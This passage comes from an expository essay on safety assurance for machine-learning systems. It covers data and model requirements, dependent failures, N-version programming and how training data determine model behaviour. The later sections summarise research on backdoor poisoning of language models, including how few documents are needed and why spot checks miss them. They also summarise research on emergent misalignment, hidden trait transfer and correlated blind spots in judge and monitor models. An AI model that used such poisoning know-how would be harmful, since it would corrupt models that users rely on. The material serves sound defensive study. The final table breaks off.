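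The two works combine all three requirements into a single target that developers can train towards, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision summarises how many signs a detector finds and how many of its detections are real, with a condition on how closely its boxes match the labelled ones. A detector that found 92% of signs and never raised a false alarm would score about 0.92 and pass, although it would miss 8% of signs when the requirement allows 5%. Developers therefore need to justify the threshold against the original requirements, as both works ask them to.

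The requirement for complete data is even harder to meet. The detector has to work across four levels of rain, four of fog, four angles of glare, three levels of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. The works require images of every viable combination. There are 1,728 combinations in all (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and Hawkins's dataset has 43 types of sign. One image of each type in each combination would take 74,304 images, but the dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations, such as thick fog with strong glare, may never occur, but developers would want far more than one image of each type in the rest. Hawkins proposes synthetic images for conditions such as heavy rain, which have too few real ones.

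The data also come from German roads, although the car is for the UK. The developers remove the signs that Britain does not use, which makes the data more relevant but does not add any missing British signs. Another requirement is to have equal numbers of images of every sign, but there are too few images of the rare wildlife warnings, so the developers merge these signs into one class. This balances the dataset by changing what the model has to distinguish, so it seems closer to revising the requirement than to meeting it.

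Developers then train many candidate models, choose one that balances misses against false alarms, and verify it on the separate images. For fog, they look for the haze level at which performance drops below the threshold. Hawkins reports that the chosen model stayed at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. This result supports the safety case only if the fog on the car's roads is no thicker than that.

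Deployment adds its own requirements. In AMLAS, engineers record their assumptions about the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive, then check that these assumptions hold in the vehicle. The stop-sign detector has to run on a small computer that needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights with less precision. This may make the model less accurate, so the engineers repeat the verification on the actual device. All three safety requirements apply in full to the converted model, even though the original model has already passed verification, as would be expected if the stages are successive steps.

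### What the York team found hard

Neither example shows how to calculate the accuracy a model needs from a failure rate for the whole car. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempted this for a lane-centring function on a US highway in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. They began with a requirement that the car stay within its safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derived a requirement that the perception system's estimate of the car's position in the lane must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, or about 1.4 seconds at the frame rate implied by the paper's other figures.

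Ordinary ways of writing requirements helped the team little. A standard template produced this requirement: "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector SHALL output the detected lane positions." It is unclear whether a model that is right nine times in ten meets it. The team's own template adds a measurable quantity, a threshold, the number of inputs over which to judge it, a permitted probability of failure, a degree of confidence and the conditions in which the requirement applies.

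Those conditions matter because the same mistake can be harmless or fatal depending on where it happens. A detector that misses a pedestrian on the pavement may cause no danger, while missing one in the car's path could kill, yet an overall accuracy figure counts the two misses equally.

Converting the hourly rate to a per-frame accuracy was harder still, because errors in video come in runs. If the model misses a worn lane marking in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. The team assumed that errors amplify over time by a factor of 1.05 and required the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated that the model could be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then adopted a lower requirement of 0.889, citing other protections in the architecture and the results of offline validation.

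This calculation is difficult to check because the paper leaves the full derivation to later work. If the error rate grew by 5% with each frame, it would multiply by about 1,000 over 143 frames, and an initial 2.7% would exceed 100%, so the figure must come from some other formula. The localisation requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but a squared error has units of square metres, and a limit on the average still allows some much larger individual errors.

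The relaxed accuracy threshold of 0.889 permits 111 wrong frames in 1,000, whereas the original calculation permitted 27. The team's separate limits on missed and false detections are still based on 27. If other protections make up for the additional errors, the argument relies on redundancy, and the engineers would have to show that those protections work when the model is wrong. They do not show this in the case study.

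Shahbeigi and colleagues state that the calculation does not cover systematic failures, such as those caused by a gap in the data. They conclude that developers must eliminate these failures, and that if developers find any reproducible failure in validation, they must go back through the safety process because the failure invalidates the earlier assumptions.

The study also leaves dataset requirements to future work, so its numerical targets stop at the model. Gauerhof and colleagues did set requirements for the data, but their five completeness requirements all specify a "sufficient" range of examples without giving a number. Neither study calculates how many foggy images a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would require. Hawkins is an author of all four of these works, so they show one research group's progress more than a consensus among engineers. However, Paterson and colleagues report that others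 have applied AMLAS, for instance to a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

### What the newer standards give to a stage

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) makes derivation the main approach for cars. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a broken processor, and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. In a functional insufficiency, everything works as built but is still not safe enough, as with a detector that never learned about umbrellas.

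ISO provides a causal model for these insufficiencies that runs from root causes through errors to their effects on safety. In the umbrella example, an engineer could trace a missed pedestrian to the learned model's poor performance on umbrellas, and then to a dataset that contains no umbrellas. The causal model is then a basis for deriving safety requirements and measures to reduce the risk.

Hawkins restates many of the resulting obligations. Each refined requirement on the AI system must trace either to something outside that system, such as a vehicle safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system, who can add other protections.

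The dataset has its own life cycle, in which developers specify, design, build, verify, validate and maintain it much as they would software. They also analyse its safety by asking which gaps could violate a safety requirement and what would prevent or mitigate them. Every dataset requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement on the AI system. This requires more data-specific work than ISO 26262 did, and none of the obligations that Hawkins restates reduces that work because the model will be tested later.

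ISO 26262 still applies to random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults, so a carmaker can decompose requirements between ordinary parts. ISO/PAS 8800's public contents list and introduction do not mention a lower level for data, training or inference. However, the clauses themselves are behind a paywall, and the preview and Hawkins's partial account are not enough to rule out such a provision.

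TR 5469 covers industry in general and sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no known set of methods reduces the risk of Class III technology enough. Parts of the same product can be in different classes. For instance, the software libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

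The report also defines usage levels, from A1 for AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-relevant system to D for AI that is segregated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Level B covers AI used "only during the development" of a safety-relevant system, such as an offline design aid. It does not cover the training stage of AI that the system uses in operation. A pedestrian detector that decides when a car brakes is at level A1, even if its training ended long ago.

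For each of the three stages, engineers define desirable properties, choose methods and set acceptance criteria. They must then show in an overall argument that the criteria together make the risk acceptable. This is again derivation, and the report's classification scheme, three-stage principle and guidance on verification do not provide for a lower integrity level for any stage. They describe a design change that separates a risk from the learned model's influence and so moves the model to usage level C, where the AI is not part of the safety function. This change resembles the further channel discussed above.

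TS 22440, a three-part successor, is to turn this guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, as a new project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, engineers are to use Part 1 with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application, and the voting and comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The published scopes of the first two parts do not mention integrity levels for stages, though a scope is too brief to show what the finished requirements will allow.

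Parallel work in aviation, called learning assurance, extends development assurance to data and training. It includes guidance from EASA and a joint SAE and EUROCAE project, ARP6983/ED-324. Under the existing ARP4754A rules, a stage could have a lower development assurance level (DAL) only as an independent member of a failure set, and a model is not independent of the data that produced it. The newer guidance would need an explicit exception to allow a reduction, and the older rules are not evidence of whether it has one.

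## Independence and the analysis of dependent failures

Engineers may lower an integrity level only for parts that are sufficiently independent. Independence has a statistical meaning and an engineering one, and two parts can satisfy either without satisfying the other.

### Terms for failing together

Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, and either is loud enough to wake the family. Their failures are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. If each alarm fails in one fire out of a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail in one fire out of ten thousand, because the joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. The failures are dependent if their joint probability differs from that product.

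The vocabulary part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail, as when a blown fuse cuts the power to both alarms. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. For example, the first alarm might short-circuit and burn out the second alarm's wiring.

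An electrician could isolate the alarms so that a short circuit in one cannot spread to the other. They would then have freedom from interference, which the safety consultancy exida, drawing on the 2011 edition, explains as the absence of cascading failures that lead to the violation of a safety goal. Independence in ISO's sense is stricter, because it also excludes common cause failures that would violate a safety goal. Alarms that share a fuse are therefore not independent, even if they are isolated from each other.

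Both definitions refer to safety goals, so some dependent failures are acceptable. If a voltage spike sets off both alarms at once, their failures are statistically dependent, but they don't violate the safety goal because the family still wakes up.

Decomposition requires "sufficient independence", but ISO's definition gives no number for how much is sufficient. Sufficiency is best understood as engineers' judgement, supported by analysis, that they have looked for plausible dependent failures and removed or controlled those that matter. Even if the alarms come from different makers and have separate batteries, a collapsing ceiling could destroy both before either sounds. An engineer might reasonably accept that risk because such a collapse is so unlikely.

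How parts fail also matters when a system compares two of them to detect faults. In one of ISO's examples, a system goes into a safe state if the readings from two temperature sensors differ by 5 °C or more. The comparison reveals a fault if one sensor drifts, but not if both drift by about the same amount. ISO calls the second case a common mode failure, which is a common cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. Similarly, if two neural networks both failed to detect the same pedestrian, their outputs would both indicate a clear road, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

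### How often two channels fail together

A channel is a complete path from input to safe action that can do the safety job by itself. Let E₁ be 1 for inputs on which channel 1 fails and 0 for all others, and define E₂ in the same way for channel 2. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over all inputs are the failure probabilities p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both channels fail, so its average is P(both). The covariance of the two is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

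Cov(E₁, E₂) = P(both) − p₁p₂

The Pearson correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Substituting this and rearranging gives

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the result if errors were independent, and the second is the effect of errors that tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two language models accept the same false claim.

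The joint probability also has limits that hold whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit applies because the two channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. The lower limit matters only for very poor channels. If each channel fails on 60% of inputs, both must fail on at least 20% of them, because the two failure rates add up to 120%. For good channels the lower limit is zero, reached when each fails only on inputs where the other works.

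The following values are for two channels that each fail on 1 input in 100.

| Error correlation ρ | P(both) | Chance that one channel fails when the other has failed |
|---|---|---|
| About −0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.0060 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure eleven times as likely as it would be under independence. That correlation is modest for learned systems, since Gorbett and colleagues measured an average of about 0.25 between the answers of paired language models.

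Correlation matters even more when the channels are more dependable. If each channel fails on 1 input in 10,000, the joint probability of failure is 10⁻⁸ under independence but about 10⁻⁵ with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand times as high. With that correlation, making each channel a hundred times more dependable makes the pair only about a hundred times more dependable, compared with ten thousand times under independence.

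Reducing the correlation can still be a mistake if it lowers accuracy too much. Suppose two channels each fail on 1% of inputs, their failures have a correlation of 0.6, and an engineer replaces one channel with an unusual design that halves the correlation but fails on 5% of inputs. The joint failure probability rises from 0.0060 to 0.0070.

When channels differ in quality, the correlation between their failures can also be low even if the worse channel provides no protection. If one fails once in 100 inputs and the other once in 1,000, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.31. At that value, the worse channel fails every time the better one does.

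### The beta factor and its origin in hardware

Engineers who design redundant hardware usually do not estimate ρ. They use the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a part's failures that come from causes it shares with its partner. Suppose two parts each fail at a rate λ. Shared causes disable both at the rate βλ, while each part fails on its own at the rate (1−β)λ. Over a life of T hours without repair, the average rate at which both are lost is roughly

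βλ + ((1−β)λ)² · T

In the earlier calculation, two independent parts that each fail once in a million hours had a joint rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If 5% of their failures have a shared cause, the joint rate rises to about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and shared causes account for 5 × 10⁻⁸ of it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, makes the same point about pairs of protective barriers, where a small common-cause term can account for most of the probability that both fail.

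Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, describes the beta-factor model as the most widely adopted approach to modelling common cause failures in the nuclear, railway and process industries. To estimate β with the IEC 61508 checklist, engineers score a system's design, implementation and operation and convert the total into a value, so they don't need detailed records of common cause failures for each system. But the estimates are often too high, and the questions reflect the technology in use when experts wrote them. Govardhan Rao also compared the checklist with railway safety records and found that the main contributors to common cause failures were operational, whereas the standard emphasises defences in the design.

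The model suits hardware because most hardware failures affect one part at a time. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) set out the underlying assumption that hardware components do not share design faults and fail mainly because each degrades separately. Hardware failures are therefore nearly independent, and β corrects for the remaining dependence.

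*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the benefits of hardware redundancy do not immediately carry over to software, because software does not wear out. Two identical copies of a sign detector miss the same signs, so β is 1 for these errors. Two detectors of different designs would have a lower β, but they have no wear-out process to ensure that most of their errors are separate. Separate wiring and cooling might earn the pair a good score on a hardware checklist even if both detectors learned from images without umbrellas.

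### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If copies of a program share design faults, engineers might use N-version programming, in which different teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, three fairly good programs can together be as reliable as one excellent program. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

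Students wrote 27 programs, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The specification came from an aerospace company and described a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work. Every program then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Each program had a different set, so that shared tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

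Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random cases and compared all 241 outputs in each case with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases in which two or more programs failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

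The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Programs from both universities failed together, so the cause was not students at one university copying each other or having the same teachers. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Comparing cosines is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be 0° but forgot that it could be 180°. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

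One objection is that the programmers were students, and most had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote several faults that other programs shared. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that the technique never works.

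Cheap AI-written code has revived the question of whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) from several vendors, using three programming languages. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

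Majority voting still helped, since a single program failed in an average of 387 tests and a group of three failed in 131. If the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed in less than one test, because the expected figure of 115 covers 1,128 possible pairs of programs and each group contains only three pairs.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment. The disagreement matters to engineers trying to reduce such failures, because a clearer specification could keep programmers from misreading it in the same way but would not fix gaps in their knowledge of rounding.

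Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 problems with programs from twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

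### Why separate work produces the same errors

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained mathematically why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

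P(both) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The sign detector for taxiing aircraft shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 2 approaches in 100 face a low sun, that half of all the detectors teams might build would miss the sign in such glare, and that every detector works on the other approaches. A detector chosen at random then has a 0.01 probability of missing the sign. Two detectors chosen at random both miss it in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of approaches. This is 50 times the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent, and corresponds to an error correlation of about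 0.49. The failures are correlated because glare makes the same approaches difficult for both detectors, even though on any approach with glare, one detector's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs make redundancy less effective. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, where no input would cause more than one program in ten to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduced the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if the programs failed independently. Reducing the probability below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. These figures are illustrative, because nobody had data on how difficulty varied in real systems.

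Adding programs to a vote can make a system worse. If 60% of programs fail on some group of inputs, a larger vote is more likely to have a wrong majority on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the dependence between programs, since the chance of a shared error changes with the input. A correlation measured in clear weather may therefore be wrong in fog.

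The model does leave room for better designs. It assumes that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. A camera and a radar find different things hard, and glare on the lens does not affect the radar. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a more general formula for a builder that makes mistakes and a checker that looks for them. Write b(x) for the probability that the builder makes a mistake on x, and t(x) for the probability that the checker misses it. If the two act independently on each particular input, a mistake gets past both with probability

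P(escape) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance can be negative if the checker is most reliable where the builder is least reliable, and the two then fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Independence is therefore a property of the pair, and the same checker may work well with one builder and badly with another. A person who reads a model's verdict before forming an opinion is a less independent checker than one who does not.

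### Tracing shared causes through the three stages

If each part's failure rate stays the same, a chain fails less often when its parts' failures overlap. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, simulated three-component systems and found that dependence made a system less reliable when any one component was enough, but more reliable when all three had to work. The formula for two parts gives the same result. A chain of two parts that each fail 1% of the time fails with probability 0.0199 if they are independent and 0.0140 if their correlation is 0.6, because more of the failures fall on the same inputs.

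Data, training and inference are successive steps, so dependence between them becomes a problem when someone counts work at one stage as protection against faults at another. Suppose a carmaker wants to check its pedestrian images less strictly because testers will examine the finished model and a runtime monitor will watch the model in the car and can override it. The carmaker is then relying on the testers and the monitor to catch what the data checks miss.

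Engineers examine such a claim through dependent failure analysis. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, they look for single events or causes that could defeat a required independence, or freedom from interference, and so violate a safety requirement. Julitz and colleagues list the kinds of connection that ISO requires engineers to consider: shared inputs, communication, interfaces, shared resources, components of the same type, systematic coupling, and insufficient protection from the environment. Most connections between the stages of a learned system are systematic, because they come from how people build it.

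For the carmaker, the analysis could go as follows:

1. List what the data, the model and the running system have in common, including the checks at each stage.
2. Imagine a specific fault in each shared item and follow it through the stages.
3. Decide whether the item affects several stages directly, as a common cause, or whether one stage passes the fault to the next, as a cascade.
4. Look for a change that would stop the fault, and check that the change does not depend on another shared item.

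The table below applies this method to invented faults. It does not reproduce an analysis by ISO or any other source.

| Shared item and example fault | Stages it reaches | Type of cause | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating-domain specification:** it omits heavy rain, so nobody collects such images, tests them or sets a limit for the monitor | Data, model, inference | Common | A separate list of conditions from accident records and road trials |
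| **Data source:** all images come from a dry city where few people carry umbrellas | Data, then model and inference through the weights | Cascading, and also common if the monitor learned from the same source | A monitor that uses radar and fixed rules |
| **Labelling rules:** labellers mark only pedestrians whose heads are visible | Data, then model and inference through the weights | Cascading, and also common if the test labels follow the same rules | Test scenes in which engineers know where every person stands |
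| **Development framework:** a software library shrinks images in a way that erases distant people | Data preparation, model, inference | Common | A separately written program that checks the results on the car's computer |
| **Teacher or judge model:** one network labels images, grades the detector and monitors it, and always misses umbrellas | Data, model, inference | Common, and also cascading where its labels train the detector | Human labels for a random sample, and a monitor of another kind |
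| **Team:** the engineers assume that someone waiting at the kerb never steps out | Data, model, inference | Common | Other people who work directly from the hazard analysis |
| **Test set:** developers use images without umbrellas to choose the model and set the monitor's threshold | Model, inference | Common | New test images that played no part in those choices |

The carmaker could not count the testers or the monitor as independent protection while these links remained. If the specification omitted rain, for instance, the data checks, the tests and the monitor could all work as planned and still allow the car to hit someone in a storm.

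The links from the data source and labelling rules to the model differ from the rest because faults cascade along them through the normal process of learning. Developers can reduce faults in the data, but they cannot isolate the model from the data it is meant to learn from. Deliberately poisoned examples would reach the model in the same way. The radar monitor can keep the mistake from reaching the brakes, although it does not prevent the model from learning it.

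Ordinary engineering techniques can stop some cascading failures at inference. If the detector and the monitor run on one processor, memory protection can keep a crash in the detector from corrupting the monitor. This gives them freedom from interference, but it does not prevent failures with a common cause, such as the missing rain, so it is not enough for decomposition.

Sharing a development framework between training and inference has a benefit as well as a risk. If both stages use the same code to shrink images, the model receives the same kind of image in the car as it did in training. Two different programs would avoid a shared bug but could introduce a mismatch between the stages. Engineers would probably do better to keep the shared code and use a second program only to check it.

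A teacher or judge model can affect more stages than most of the other items. Gorbett and colleagues note that developers use language models to grade benchmarks, filter training text, supply rewards during training and monitor deployed models. If one model does all four jobs, its blind spots affect every stage. Buying the judge from another vendor may not solve this, because two vendors' models may have learned from the same public text. Ghanem therefore distinguishes several things a builder and a checker can share, including data, the ancestry of their weights, vendor, tools, and what the check compares the output with.

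Separate teams are also a weaker remedy than they appear. The students in Virginia and California had no contact and still made the same errors about angles. A second team helps most if it also starts from different information. If it receives the first team's interpretation of "crossing the road", it will probably repeat any mistake in that interpretation.

Using the same test set at several stages can leave the same faults in each, although the test set does not introduce faults into the data. Developers are likely to fix the faults that the test images reveal in the detector and the monitor, but the others will remain in both. Images from a new source would reveal more of them, unless the collectors took their list of conditions from the same incomplete specification.

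The specification is the most important dependency to remove, because several of the other remedies depend on someone knowing which conditions matter, and that knowledge usually comes from the specification. Accident records and road trials are useful because they contain events that the developers did not think of, but they cannot make the list of conditions complete, since some dangerous conditions are too rare to have appeared in them.

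Driving conditions can also make protections dependent even when they have no part, team or dataset in common. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car's ability to track other vehicles and the injuries from a collision are statistically dependent, which increases the overall risk. Heavy rain might have this effect because it obscures the camera's view and lengthens the braking distance, so the car collides at a higher speed.

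Tracing causes is therefore not enough to establish how independent two protections are. Even if the carmaker broke every link in the table, a separately developed monitor with its own camera might fail in the same glare as the detector. ISO's method could identify glare as an environmental cause, but engineers would have to measure how often it makes both fail.

Ghanem proposes a test for this. Engineers measure how often the checker misses the builder's own mistakes and divide that by how often it misses comparable mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the carmaker's monitor misses 30% of the detector's real errors but only 5% of errors that engineers planted, the ratio is 6. If the detector is wrong on 1% of inputs, the monitor would miss errors on 0.3% of inputs, rather than the 0.05% estimated from planted errors alone. However, the ratio may be high only because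 the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones.

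## How far training data determine the model's behaviour

Developers cannot isolate a model from its training data, but a separate requirement for the data could still be useful if small faults in the data had only small effects, or if people could predict the model's behaviour by inspecting the data. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on language models, by altering the training data and measuring what changed.

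### A fixed number of bad documents

Data requirements often set a percentage limit, such as the share of labels that may be wrong. Such limits work much better for scattered labelling mistakes than for tampering.

Developers collect much of a language model's pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish text intended to change the models trained on it. Such poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to measure how many poisoned documents are needed to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger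 phrase.

Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, while 100 documents were too few to do this. The largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

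Suppose a developer requires that no more than 0.001% of the tokens come from tampered documents. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that permits 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the average length in the experiment, which is six times the 250 that the attack needs. Spot checks would not help much. If every document were that length, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents, and a team that read 100,000 at random would have a 15% chance of seeing any of the 250 tampered ones.

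Clean text may offer so little protection because none of it contains the trigger. Correct labels can outweigh a few wrong ones, but nothing in the clean documents contradicts the pattern that gibberish follows the trigger.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

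The pretraining experiments planted only simple behaviours, namely producing gibberish and, in another set of runs, switching from English to German. More complex behaviours may need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that developers do before release. The study therefore shows how little text can put a narrow fault into a model, but not how often such a fault would reach users.

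### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

Training data can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody would have planned, unlike a backdoor, whose effect the poisoner intends. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

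In the controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Someone who inspected only the code could not have distinguished the dataset that made the model malicious from the security-class dataset.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, extended the experiment to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each field also had a matching set of correct answers. Training on any of the wrong sets caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so the errors that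 reviewers are most likely to miss were at least as harmful as the obvious ones.

Later studies have found similar or higher rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the rate in Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial data. These studies used different questions and graders, so the rates are only roughly comparable. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect is robust across model families and sizes, but researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects.

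Low rates of misalignment need more cautious interpretation. *Position* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on odd but harmless preferences about aesthetics or excrement. A grader judged 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, to be misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% that an earlier study found after training on bad code. Some of what researchers measure may therefore be a reaction to any unusual data. This cannot easily explain rates of 30% or 40%, and it does not help someone writing a data requirement, because it means that harmless data can also cause the measured fault.

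The share of bad training data that makes a model misaligned can differ between subjects. Wang and colleagues tested this by mixing right and wrong answers in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when three quarters were wrong. A limit on bad data based on the code experiment would therefore have been far too lax for health. When only 5% of the data were bad, their tests found no misaligned answers, but a pattern of activity inside the network, which they associate with toxic characters, had already strengthened.

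Adding good data can also hide a fault without removing it. In an experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), harmful fish recipes made up 20% of the training data, and the researchers compared the model's answers in marine settings with its answers elsewhere. They conclude that mixing in benign data can leave misalignment that appears only in contexts like those of the bad examples. In another experiment, misalignment on some questions fell as the share of insecure code in the training data rose. Developers therefore cannot assume that halving the bad data will reduce the fault on every question.

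The model's behaviour also depends on what it learned before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones because they make bad advice more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of these characters and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, a team that checks 6,000 fine-tuning examples is examining only part of the cause.

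*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful training examples cause more misalignment than others, and that data attribution can identify the influential ones by estimating how much each example contributed to a behaviour. An error count that treats all wrong answers alike would not show these differences.

Small amounts of good data can also have large effects. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5%. Because a little late training can change so much, they advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training.

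### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could have found all the bad advice in these experiments. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used training data with no visible fault. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the team had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

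Ordinary prose can also transmit a preference from a teacher model to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave teachers 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software to paraphrase without changing the meaning. A second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words connected with the teacher's favourite animal. In another version, the sentences were hostile to that animal. The table gives the increase in students' preference for the animal, in percentage points, compared with students that learned from a teacher with no favourite.

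| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
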